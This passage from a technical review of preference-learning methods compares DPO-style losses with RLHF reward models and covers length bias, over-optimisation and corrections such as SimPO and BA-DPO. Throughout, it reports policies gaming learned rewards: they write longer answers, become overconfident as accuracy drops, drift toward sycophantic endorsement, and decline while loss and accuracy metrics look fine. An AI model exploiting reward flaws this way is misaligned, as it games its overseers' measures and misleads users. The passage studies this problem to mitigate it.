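A preference for longer answers that is too weak to notice in individual labels could therefore double the length of answers, with or without a separate reward model. The calculation assumes that raters would keep favouring extra tokens at the same rate in answers far longer than any they saw. Real raters would probably stop, but a model that has learned a simple rule about length may not.

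### Which policies rely on length most

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* extends Park and colleagues' measurement to several model sizes. For responses that each trained policy wrote to held-out prompts, the researchers fitted the regression

log(policy(y) / reference(y)) = γ × length(y) + error

and recorded R², the share of the variation that length explained. Pythia models with 1 billion parameters relied on length much more than those with 2.8 or 6.9 billion. At every size, length also explained more of the variation when the KL budget was smaller.

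That is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that a smaller beta, which allows more KL divergence, produces longer answers, because R² measures the share of the policy's change that follows length, not the size of the change. A tightly constrained policy changes little, but a larger share of that change follows length. The researchers hypothesize that a policy with limited capacity or a tight constraint learns simple features first.

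### Length corrections inside the loss

Park and colleagues derived their penalty by subtracting α × length from the reward in the RLHF objective. Carrying this change through the derivation of DPO adds one term to the loss:

loss = −log σ(implicit reward gap + α × (preferred length − rejected length))

The added term accounts for part of the raters' choice, so training changes the policy less when raters prefer the longer response. With α = 0.01, the pair's initial weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.27 if the preferred response is 100 tokens longer than the other, and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

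The scaling-law study tested this penalty on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty shifted the curve relating win rate to KL divergence, and at small KL divergences the penalised model did worse than ordinary DPO. Over-optimisation continued and may even have got worse, so length was not the only feature that training had exploited.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the sum over tokens with an average and dropped the reference model:

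reward = (beta / length(y)) × log policy(y | x)

loss = −log σ(reward of preferred − reward of rejected − γ)

The term γ is the margin by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the other's. Two answers with the same average log-probability per token now get the same reward, regardless of length. On AlpacaEval 2, with win rates corrected for length, Mistral-7B won 21.5% of comparisons after SimPO, 17.4% after DPO with Park and colleagues' penalty, and 15.1% after ordinary DPO. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, the win rate fell to 11.9% and the model wrote long, repetitive text.

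They also measured the correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability per token, which was 0.82 for SimPO without division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. These figures do not predict how much a model writes, since DPO had a higher correlation than SimPO but its answers were about as long or slightly shorter.

Dividing by length can also make answers too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO's answers averaged 250 tokens and SimPO's only 15. One SimPO answer was just "Sure!", where the preferred response in the data offered to send links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, so an automatic judge would not have exposed the problem.

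### Removing length from an explicit reward model

With a separate reward model, developers can correct the training data, the scores or the network. Singhal and colleagues tried the first two. To correct the data, they balanced the preference pairs so that longer and shorter responses won equally often for any given difference in length. On Stack, this cut the reward model's correlation with length from 0.55 to −0.09, and PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens that beat standard PPO's 257-token answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted preferences little better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

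Subtracting a length penalty from the scores was no more reliable. On WebGPT and Stack, PPO failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, answers became shorter but won only 44% of comparisons with answers from standard PPO.

Later methods change the network. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train a reward model to maximise

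I(predicted preference; prompt and responses) − λ × I(predicted preference; attribute)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and the attribute could be relative length, format or sycophancy. Earlier corrections mostly removed linear correlation, which can be zero even when the score depends on length in a more complicated way. Mutual information is zero only if the two quantities are independent.

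Exact mutual information is too hard to compute, so Li and colleagues use bounds. For the first term, they minimise the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For the second, they train a small extra network to predict the attribute from the reward model's internal representation of the pair. They then adjust the reward model so that the predictions fit the pair's true attribute no better than they fit attributes taken from other pairs. In their experiments, the method reduced all three biases and improved the policies trained on the corrected reward. But the method targeted those three biases, and a correction can affect others.

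### Reward bias substitution

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that removing one bias from a reward can make the policy exploit another. Features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another and partly informative about quality. When a correction stops the policy from earning reward through one of them, training may make it rely more on the others.

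The covariance formula from the analysis of sycophancy shows how this can happen. Suppose that length and expressed confidence, both measured in standard deviations, are normally distributed in the reference model's answers, with a correlation of −0.5 because hedging makes answers longer. Suppose also that the learned reward is 0.15 × length + 0.1 × confidence. At beta = 0.1, the optimal policy's average confidence is (0.1 − 0.5 × 0.15) / 0.1 = 0.25 standard deviations higher than the reference model's. If length is removed from the reward, the increase is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1 standard deviation, four times as large, although the weight on confidence has not changed. If the two features were uncorrelated in the reference model, removing length would not change the policy's average confidence.

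Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by what happens to the trained policy:

| True quality | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | success | contaminated success |
| Stays the same | no effect | neutral substitution |
| Falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

They proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the test includes each response's true reward. For the proof, they constructed four reference models with identical test data, reward and correction but different outcomes. Measuring true quality and the other biases on the policy's own responses, before and after the correction, is enough to distinguish the outcomes.

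#### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

To demonstrate substitution, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA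 accuracy stayed at the original model's level, which rules out GRPO alone as the cause.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm that standard checks miss. It is weaker evidence that the harm came from redirected optimisation. The penalty was a fixed amount rather than an estimate of how much the reward model overrated length, so it may have been too strong. The rise in confidence was also small compared with the loss of accuracy.

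#### Published corrections under a second test

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested a published method that adjusts reward scores using a smooth curve fitted to the relation between reward and length. Across all AlpacaEval prompts together, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the adjustment made four leading reward models favour shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias. When one reward model was used to choose the best of several answers to GSM8K's school maths problems, the adjustment lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

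Of 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, none reported enough to establish success by the framework's standard. Five, including Singhal et al. and Park et al., showed true quality falling in at least one setting. Twelve others showed an improvement in the trained policy but did not track enough other biases to rule out substitution of one bias for another.

The framework also covers DPO, where a correction to the loss changes the implicit reward and the policy together. A length penalty in DPO can therefore shift the policy towards another bias, just as a penalty on an explicit reward can. That other bias might be sycophancy. In 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users whom others had judged to be at fault, those that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. Rewarding brevity might therefore favour endorsement,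 although the GRPO experiment found no significant change in sycophancy.

### Estimating the raters' bias with BA-DPO

Park and colleagues had to choose the strength of their penalty by hand. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, estimate it from the labels, and for any attribute that a program can detect:

loss = −log σ(implicit reward gap + θ × (attribute of preferred − attribute of rejected))

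The attribute is 1 if a response has it and 0 otherwise, and θ is the raters' bias towards it. There can be one θ for everyone or one for each rater. Training adjusts θ and the policy together. With θ = 0.8, a pair starts with a weight of 0.31 instead of 0.5 if the rater preferred the response with the attribute, and 0.69 if the rater preferred the one without it. If both responses have the attribute, or neither does, the update is the same as in DPO.

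Ferrara and colleagues proved that comparisons can reveal how raters' biases differ but not their average bias. Adding c to the reward of every response with the attribute and subtracting c from every rater's θ leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The labels are therefore equally consistent with raters being biased towards long answers and with long answers being better. But the choice of c strongly affects the policy, because adding c to the reward multiplies the odds of the attribute by exp(c / beta). By default, BA-DPO starts θ at zero and the policy at the reference model, which kept the attribute close to its original frequency in the experiments. Any bias in the reference model therefore remains unless the developer sets a different target.

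BA-DPO was tested against a known bias by adding signatures with gender- and race-coded names to UltraFeedback responses and simulating 60 biased raters. The reference models used each group of names about half the time. DPO raised the favoured groups' share to between 96% and 99%, and BA-DPO removed 81–95% of that shift.

#### Length and Markdown in real labels

They then used MultiPref, which has 30,847 judgements from 227 real annotators, and counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. To check the implicit reward, they calculated how much more accurately it predicted held-out labels for pairs with a long response than for other pairs. A large positive gap suggests that the policy has absorbed the raters' preference for length, and a negative gap suggests that it has learned to favour short answers.

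| | Qwen2.5 0.5B: tokens | Qwen2.5 0.5B: accuracy gap | Llama 3.1 8B: tokens | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| DPO with length penalty | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO, one θ for all raters | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

The length penalty shortened answers most but reversed the bias. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, contrary to its purpose and to Lu and colleagues' own results. BA-DPO removed about half of the added length and most of the accuracy gap, though the uncertainty range for its gap included zero for the smaller model.

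The annotators favoured Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, about as strongly as length. Responses with either attribute won roughly 73% of comparisons against responses without it. But DPO amplified only length. It raised the share of Qwen answers with Markdown from 58% to 62%, a change smaller than the uncertainty between training runs, and left Llama's share almost unchanged. The implicit reward still showed an accuracy gap of about 0.07 for Markdown in both models. So a bias can be present in the reward but barely visible in the policy's answers, at least after that amount of training.

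Correcting the length bias did not remove the formatting bias. SamPO left most of the Markdown gap in the smaller model. With the length penalty at its published strength of α = 0.02, answers fell to 138 tokens and the Markdown rate rose to 70%, higher than under DPO. This fits Lamparth and colleagues' account of substitution. BA-DPO has a related weakness. When the researchers declared only one of the two name biases, BA-DPO removed only part of it and left the other in the policy.

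### Which reward is easier to correct

An explicit reward model is easier to examine and edit than DPO's implicit reward. Developers can score any text with it, subtract a penalty and use best-of-n sampling to see which answers the new score selects, before they train a policy. DPO's implicit reward doesn't exist until the policy is trained, so Park and colleagues could detect its length bias only in the trained policy's answers, and they had to retrain the policy to try a different penalty.

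That advantage helps more with finding a bias than with removing one. PPO often failed when Singhal and colleagues penalised length, and Lamparth and colleagues' edited reward produced a less accurate model. Corrections to DPO need only an extra term in the loss, and BA-DPO can estimate the size of that term during training. With either method, developers must still decide how much to value length, because they can't learn this from the comparisons, and must check the finished policy for biases they did not target.

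None of these experiments applied the same correction to both kinds of reward with the same labels, so the size of the explicit model's advantage is unknown. Ferrara and colleagues point out that their bias term would also work for training an explicit reward model, which would make such a comparison straightforward.

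## Over-optimisation measured in direct preference methods

When Gao and colleagues optimised policies against a learned reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell. Direct methods do not optimise against a learned reward model, so they might have avoided this pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested this in 2024 by training policies to different distances from the reference model and measuring the quality of their answers.

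The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, then trained them for one pass through about 92,000 preference pairs. They used DPO and two other direct methods, identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). They tested seven values of beta for each method and model size, for a total of 63 configurations. The three methods differ only in the loss they apply to z, the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses.

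| Method | Loss | Where the loss stops widening the gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | nowhere |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | at z = 1, and it pulls larger gaps back |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | at z = 1 |

Each policy then summarised 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared its summaries with those in the dataset.

For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Most runs with loose constraints performed best after training on about a quarter of the data. After that, their summaries got worse while KL divergence kept growing, even though the policy had not yet seen any preference pair twice.

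Larger models over-optimised less. At the same beta, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference model than the larger ones did and began to over-optimise almost immediately. It also relied most on length. IPO generally ended at a lower KL divergence than DPO or SLiC and lost less quality, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline in quality.

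The researchers fitted Gao and colleagues' PPO law to these results, with win rate in place of gold reward and d again standing for the square root of the KL divergence:

win rate = d(a − b log d)

The typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the form of Gao and colleagues' law for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well. The results are good evidence of a rise and fall, but we can't tell from them which of the two laws direct methods follow.

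The usual training statistics did not reveal the decline. For DPO and SLiC, a policy's win rate had little or no relation to how accurately its implicit reward predicted people's choices. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared within each model size. Training loss was no more useful for predicting win rate, so a developer who watched only loss and accuracy could easily train past the peak win rate.

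### GPT-4 as the judge

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold reward model both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, whereas in the Pythia experiments people labelled the pairs and GPT-4 was the judge. A policy that learned the labellers' preferences perfectly could still score lower where GPT-4 disagreed with them, so part of the decline might reflect that disagreement. GPT-4's known preference for longer summaries could also hide some of the decline, since training tends to lengthen answers. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the pattern across many runs is much stronger evidence than any single comparison.

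In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same summarisation task, but used one gold reward model both to label the preferences and to judge the outputs. At a beta of 0.01, DPO's performance still peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, so disagreement between labeller and judge can't be the whole explanation.

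The Pythia models are small and old by 2026 standards, but a check on the newer Gemma2-2B, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, gave similar curves for DPO and SLiC. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested Cohere's Command R models with up to 35 billion parameters. They used a separate reward model to compare the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other chat models. The best results again came partway through training. Size alone had not removed the problem in the 7-billion-parameter runs, where DPO and IPO could lose quality after about 1,000 steps.

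### IPO and the missing limit

Azar and colleagues designed IPO in 2023 because they thought DPO's loss would not keep the policy near the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equally often, and A wins every comparison in the data. DPO's loss is 0.31 when the implicit reward gap between A and B is 1, 0.049 when it is 3, and 0.0067 when it is 5. Widening the gap always lowers the loss, so the best policy under this loss never gives B.

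A larger beta slows the fall of B's probability towards zero but can't prevent it. At beta = 1, a gap of 3 leaves B with a probability of 4.7%, and a gap of 5 leaves it with 0.7%. At beta = 0.1, a gap of only 1 cuts B's probability to 0.005%.

Unanimous data are common because many datasets have only one label per pair. If people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, the ideal policy at beta = 1 gives A 60% of the time. With a single label, DPO pushes the policy towards always giving the answer that label favours, which 40% of the time will be the less popular one. Training an explicit reward model on the same label also pushes the two answers' scores apart, but in practice the scores stay finite. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises Azar and colleagues' view that removing the learned reward also removes an important source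 of regularisation, meaning pressure against extreme solutions.

IPO replaces the reward with the probability of winning. It maximises

average chance of beating a response from a fixed comparison policy − beta × KL(policy, reference)

A probability can't exceed 1, so the benefit of favouring an answer has a limit. Suppose the comparison policy gives A and B equally often. A beats B every time and ties with itself, so its chance of winning is 0.75, and B's is 0.25. By the same formula as in RLHF, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by exp((0.75 − 0.25) / beta). The log of the odds should therefore rise by 1 / (2 × beta), and IPO's loss makes this the target:

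loss = (log(policy(preferred) / reference(preferred)) − log(policy(rejected) / reference(rejected)) − 1 / (2 × beta))²

Now beta determines the destination. In the example, B ends with a probability of 38% at beta = 1 and 0.7% at beta = 0.1. (The Pythia experiments used a target twice as large, which is equivalent to halving beta.)

IPO also changes the policy less than DPO does when labels are mixed. If A wins 60% of many comparisons, the Pythia version of IPO settles at an implicit reward gap of 0.2, while DPO settles at 0.405. Some of IPO's lower KL divergence therefore comes from the meaning of beta in its loss, so a fair comparison has to use policies with equal divergence.

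*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) credits IPO with resolving over-optimisation, but "reducing" would be more accurate. The claim has some support from a small synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues, described in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. However, the Pythia models also got worse under IPO, except at the largest size.

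A fixed target also has drawbacks. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can reach zero loss and still leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one, if the reference model favoured the rejected response strongly enough. For example, if the reference model gives A only 1% of the time, IPO at beta = 0.2 would stop raising A's probability at 11%, even if everyone preferred A.

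Under IPO, extra evidence that one response is better than another can also shrink the gap between them. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and the target gap for each pair is 5. IPO then puts A and C 10 apart. If the data also include a comparison in which A beats C, that pair has a target of 5 too, and the best fit to all three targets puts A and C only 6.7 apart.

A lower risk of over-optimisation also does not guarantee better answers. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) reproduces benchmark results from Meng and colleagues for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.3%, compared with 35.6% for IPO. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, IPO scored 8.3 and DPO 8.0.

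### When preferred answers become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on how much the preferred response's probability changes relative to the rejected one's. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 1%, and training cuts the preferred response to 0.1% and the rejected one to 0.001%. At beta = 1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.010, which looks like successful training, but the policy now produces the preferred response a tenth as often. The lost probability has gone to other responses, which may be better or worse.

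Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) proved in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that, if no response appears in more than one pair and the policy is flexible enough, DPO's loss reaches its lowest value whenever the rejected responses have zero probability and the preferred ones have more than zero. A policy can therefore minimise the loss while almost never giving a preferred response.

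They also used a simple language model to show why training might move in this direction. Suppose a policy writes three-word answers by drawing each word independently from "Paris", "is", "lovely" and "ugly", at first with equal probability. Raters prefer "Paris is lovely" to "Paris is ugly". The shared words cancel in the gradient, so training raises the weight of "lovely" and lowers that of "ugly". Once the weight of "lovely" is 20 times larger and that of "ugly" 20 times smaller, the policy writes "lovely lovely lovely" 75% of the time, and the probability of the preferred answer has fallen from 1.6% to 0.2%.

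IPO would stop sooner, but at beta = 0.1 it would still reach its target too late, with "lovely lovely lovely" at 62% and the preferred answer at 0.4%. This happens because, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, IPO limits the change in the ratio between two responses' probabilities but doesn't keep either probability close to its starting value. Real language models choose each word in context, so they rarely fail this crudely. But the example suggests that pairs of very similar responses are the most dangerous, because little besides the differing words affects the update.

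Some decline is normal, however. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO begins, so those responses resemble samples from the reference model. The average of log(policy / reference) over them is then approximately

−KL(reference, policy)

The average log-ratio of policy to reference probability, measured on responses sampled from the reference model, is zero at the start of training and negative for any policy that differs from the reference. A policy can't change much without making typical reference responses less likely. In the Pythia experiments, win rates improved as this average fell, and got worse only after the average fell past a certain point.

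Shi and colleagues looked for signs that a policy has been over-optimised. Their best models neither assigned the highest probability to preferred responses nor had the widest gap between preferred and rejected ones. A somewhat lower probability for preferred responses went with more varied answers, which seemed to help on new prompts, while a higher probability went with better factual recall on two question-answering tests.

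Shi and colleagues found two warning signs in the probabilities for the next token. The first comes from the entropy of the ten most likely tokens, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them. Under DPO and IPO, entropy first rose as the tokens of preferred responses lost some of their lead. It later fell, which Shi and colleagues interpret as other tokens taking over, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in quality. The second sign is a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes the output more random and can lead a model to switch languages in the middle of an answer. Unlike a win rate, both signs take little computation to monitor during training.

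A common safeguard is to add a second loss term that rewards the model for giving preferred responses high probability. Shi and colleagues found that this term made little difference unless it changed those probabilities, and that raising them too far could hurt performance.

### Overfitting or the same failure

Researchers disagree about what to call this decline. DPO doesn't sample responses or send them to a scorer, so its decline may be ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits its training data at the expense of everything else. It would then differ from reward over-optimisation as Dai and colleagues describe it, in which a policy explores and finds responses that a reward model overrates. Fisch and colleagues say that DPO's runaway gap could be classic overfitting, though, unusually, the policy may hardly ever produce the good responses it trained on.

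*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* treats the decline as a form of over-optimisation, while accepting that its cause may differ from that in RLHF. It argues in part that DPO does score unseen text, using the policy itself as the scorer. In a token-by-token analysis of DPO, the value of each token includes an estimate of how well the response could continue. This estimate covers every possible next token, including those that never follow in the data. When beta is small, the highest estimate dominates, so a single overrated token can distort the values of the tokens before it.

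Simple overfitting does not explain the measurements well. Quality fell during the first pass through the data, before the policy had trained on any pair twice. Overfitting should also make the implicit reward less accurate on held-out pairs as quality falls, but the researchers found no such relation.

A more direct test would measure the implicit reward's accuracy at each stage of training on held-out pairs from the dataset and on new pairs generated by the policy, using a gold reward to label both. If accuracy fell on both, the problem would be overfitting. If it fell only on the policy's own responses, DPO would share the weakness that Dai and colleagues measured in an explicit reward model. Park and colleagues' results point towards the second outcome, at least for length, because the implicit reward depended on length in the policy's own answers but hardly at all in the preference data.

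Another test is to train on fresh responses, because a policy can't overfit a fixed set of pairs if the pairs keep changing. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Tang and colleagues compared online methods, which train this way, with offline ones in 2024. The online methods also over-optimised but lost less quality, and gaps in the offline data did not convincingly explain the difference. This suggests that a fixed dataset worsens over-optimisation but isn't its only cause. The dispute remains unsettled because online methods usually get their labels from a learned model, which brings back the kind of error Gao and colleagues studied.

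### Giving less weight to outdated pairs

Nguyen and colleagues blame the decline on a KL penalty that works only near the start of training. For small gaps, the DPO loss is approximately

0.693 − z/2 + z²/8

The second term pushes the policy to widen the gap, and the third limits how far the gap widens. If the responses in the data came from the current policy, the third term would act like a KL penalty. But the responses are fixed, so they become less representative of the policy's output as the policy changes.

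Importance sampling, a standard statistical correction, adjusts for this. Nguyen and colleagues multiply the loss on each pair by

(policy(preferred) / reference(preferred)) × (policy(rejected) / reference(rejected))

and cap the result, because a few huge weights could otherwise destabilise training. If the policy gives the preferred response half as often as the reference model and the rejected one a tenth as often, the pair's weight is 0.05. Pairs that no longer resemble the policy's output thus lose nearly all their influence.

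In the summarisation experiment at beta = 0.01, this method kept improving or held steady over two passes through the data and settled at about 30 nats of KL divergence. Most of the other remedies peaked early and then declined, as DPO did. Gains on other tasks were smaller. When the policy was trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the method's win rate was 6.3%, compared with 5.8% for DPO.

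Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping. The average weight shrinks during training, so the updates become small before they can do much harm. The method provides no new information about responses outside the data, but developers don't need a separate test set to find the stopping point.

### A different penalty for each pair

Lee and colleagues instead let beta vary. For each pair, their method estimates how strongly the policy would favour the preferred response if beta were slightly smaller or larger. It gets both estimates by combining the policy and reference model outputs that DPO already computes. If a smaller beta would separate the two responses better and a larger one would separate them worse, the pair gets the smaller beta. If the reverse holds, the pair gets the larger one, and otherwise beta stays the same. The average beta over the batch becomes the starting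 value for the next step.

On AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction, Lee and colleagues' method gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 46.4%, compared with 40.3% for DPO, and Mistral-7B-Instruct a win rate of 35.6%, compared with 26.8%. Llama's MT-Bench score was the same under both methods. Lee and colleagues also trained Gemma-2-2B at four starting values of beta. Their method's best win rate was higher than DPO's, and it used KL divergence more efficiently than a rival method that periodically updates the reference model. These results show better quality for a given amount of movement from the reference model, but not that quality stops falling once a policy has moved too far.

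### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Fisch and colleagues' remedy brings back the explicit reward model. They train one on the preference pairs, score every response in the data once, and then train the policy to reproduce the differences between scores:

loss = (r(A) − r(B) − implicit reward gap between A and B)²

This is distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs. The policy still learns from a fixed dataset, without reinforcement learning or fresh samples. But each pair now has a finite target that depends on the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses. IPO is the special case in which every preferred response scores 1 and every rejected one scores 0. If the scores were the true rewards and the data covered every possible response, distillation would produce the optimal RLHF policy.

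To test the method on biased data, Fisch and colleagues relabelled the Reddit summaries with a gold reward model and selected sets of 30,000 pairs. The share of pairs won by the longer summary varied from 20% to 80% across the sets. They trained PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, on each set. When longer summaries won half the pairs or fewer, every version of distillation earned a significantly higher gold reward than DPO or IPO. When longer summaries won more than 60%, distillation from a single reward model did best.

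On data that favoured short summaries, the strongest version used five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. In each batch, the policy moved towards whichever reward model it already matched best, while a KL penalty kept it near the reference model. The closest match was often a reward model with the opposite bias to the data, which may explain why this version did best. Fisch and colleagues built the five subsets around length because they knew in advance that it was the problem, so the same design would offer less protection against a bias nobody suspected.

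The benefit was small without a deliberate bias. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, answers from the five-model version beat the starting model's 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons, the five-model version won 49.7% and DPO won 46.9%, with the rest tied. Fisch and colleagues did not measure how quality changes with KL divergence, so their experiments can't show whether distillation stops quality from rising and then falling as divergence grows. The experiments show that adding a separate reward model can produce a better policy than training without one on the same biased labels.

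## Responses the preference data never covered

A preference dataset usually holds one pair of responses per prompt, a tiny fraction of those the policy could write. Xu and colleagues studied how DPO affects the remaining responses in 2024 and proved that every policy RLHF can reach also minimises the DPO loss. But RLHF cannot reach every policy that minimises this loss, because some of them favour responses that are absent from the preference data.

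The first half of the theorem follows from DPO's derivation. If an explicit reward model fits the labels as well as possible, the implicit reward of its optimal RLHF policy predicts the same choices, so that policy also has the lowest possible DPO loss. DPO can therefore reach any policy that RLHF can reach by exploiting a reward model's mistakes.

Xu and colleagues gave an example with three responses, A, B and C, and a single comparison, in which A beat B. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, and the policy gives them with probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^beta). The loss is lowest whenever b is zero and a is not, so C can have almost any probability.

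| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy with minimal DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

RLHF can't produce the policy in the middle row, because its optimum never gives a response that the reference model rules out.

### Two limits of the example

The difference between the methods depends on C having zero probability under the reference model, but real language models give every possible response some probability, however small. If the reference model produced C once in a million answers, C would have a finite implicit reward, and an explicit reward model could assign C the same score without fitting the single comparison any worse. The data don't determine C's score under either method. At beta = 0.1, a reward model that scored C 1.53 points above A would lead RLHF to produce C 90% of the time.

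Training also need not reach a given minimum of the loss. If each response has its own adjustable parameter, DPO's updates raise A's parameter, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. Starting from equal probabilities, raising A's parameter by 3 and lowering B's by 3 takes A's probability to 95% and cuts C's from 33% to under 5%. So in this simple case training moves away from the bad minimum. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2025) make this objection to a related proof in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). That proof requires parameters to change even though no data affect them.

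In a neural network, however, the same parameters determine the probability of every response, so an update that favours one response over another can also make a third more likely. Xu and colleagues tested this with eight prompts, eight responses to each, and small networks for the policy and the reward model. The preference pairs covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23, although it was not the best answer. The explicit reward model also gave some uncovered responses too high a reward, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low, and the policy learned the best answers.

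### More responses than comparisons

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives a more general reason why the loss has many minima. A policy can make all the compared responses to a prompt less likely by the same factor, and shift the freed probability to unseen responses, without changing the loss. Ruling this out would require comparisons that connect every possible response to the prompt, which is impossible for text.

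The paper illustrates this with two conflicting labels, one ranking A above B and the other ranking B above A. The loss is lowest when the policy changes the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, a policy that splits its answers evenly between them minimizes the loss. So does a policy that gives each of them 0.1% of the time and gives C, a response absent from the preference data, 99.8% of the time.

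This example proves that the loss can't rule out the bad policy but, like Xu and colleagues' example, doesn't prove that training would reach it. At the reference model, the two labels push the policy in opposite directions with equal force, so training on both together would not move it.

To see where training does go, the researchers built a toy problem shaped like a tree. A small recurrent network makes three choices in a row, much as a language model chooses one token after another. Each choice has three options, so the network can produce 27 sequences. They first trained the network to imitate three of the sequences, then gave it a single preference between two of those three. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at beta values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

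All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the preference pair, mostly to a few of them. The sequences in the pair often became much less likely. DPO's results varied widely between runs, and in one run it kept much of the probability on the preferred sequence. That variation is consistent with a loss that has many minima, where the one training approaches depends on chance. The researchers did not train a policy with RLHF on the same tree, so the experiment can't show whether RLHF would have avoided the problem.

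### Safety data and code competitions

Xu and colleagues then tested larger models, using Llama-2-7B and SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels responses for both helpfulness and safety. In each pair, they treated the more helpful response as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Their first reference model was trained on Alpaca, a different set of instructions and answers, so its responses were unlike those in the preference data. To reduce this mismatch, they fine-tuned it further on SafeRLHF's safe responses. They scored the results with separate evaluation models that were not used in training.

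| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
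| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Reducing the mismatch raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from imitating safe responses, which would make a model safer even without preference training. PPO reached a safety rate of 99.5% despite the mismatch. In iterative DPO, the latest policy generates new responses in each round and a learned reward model labels them. Iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful.

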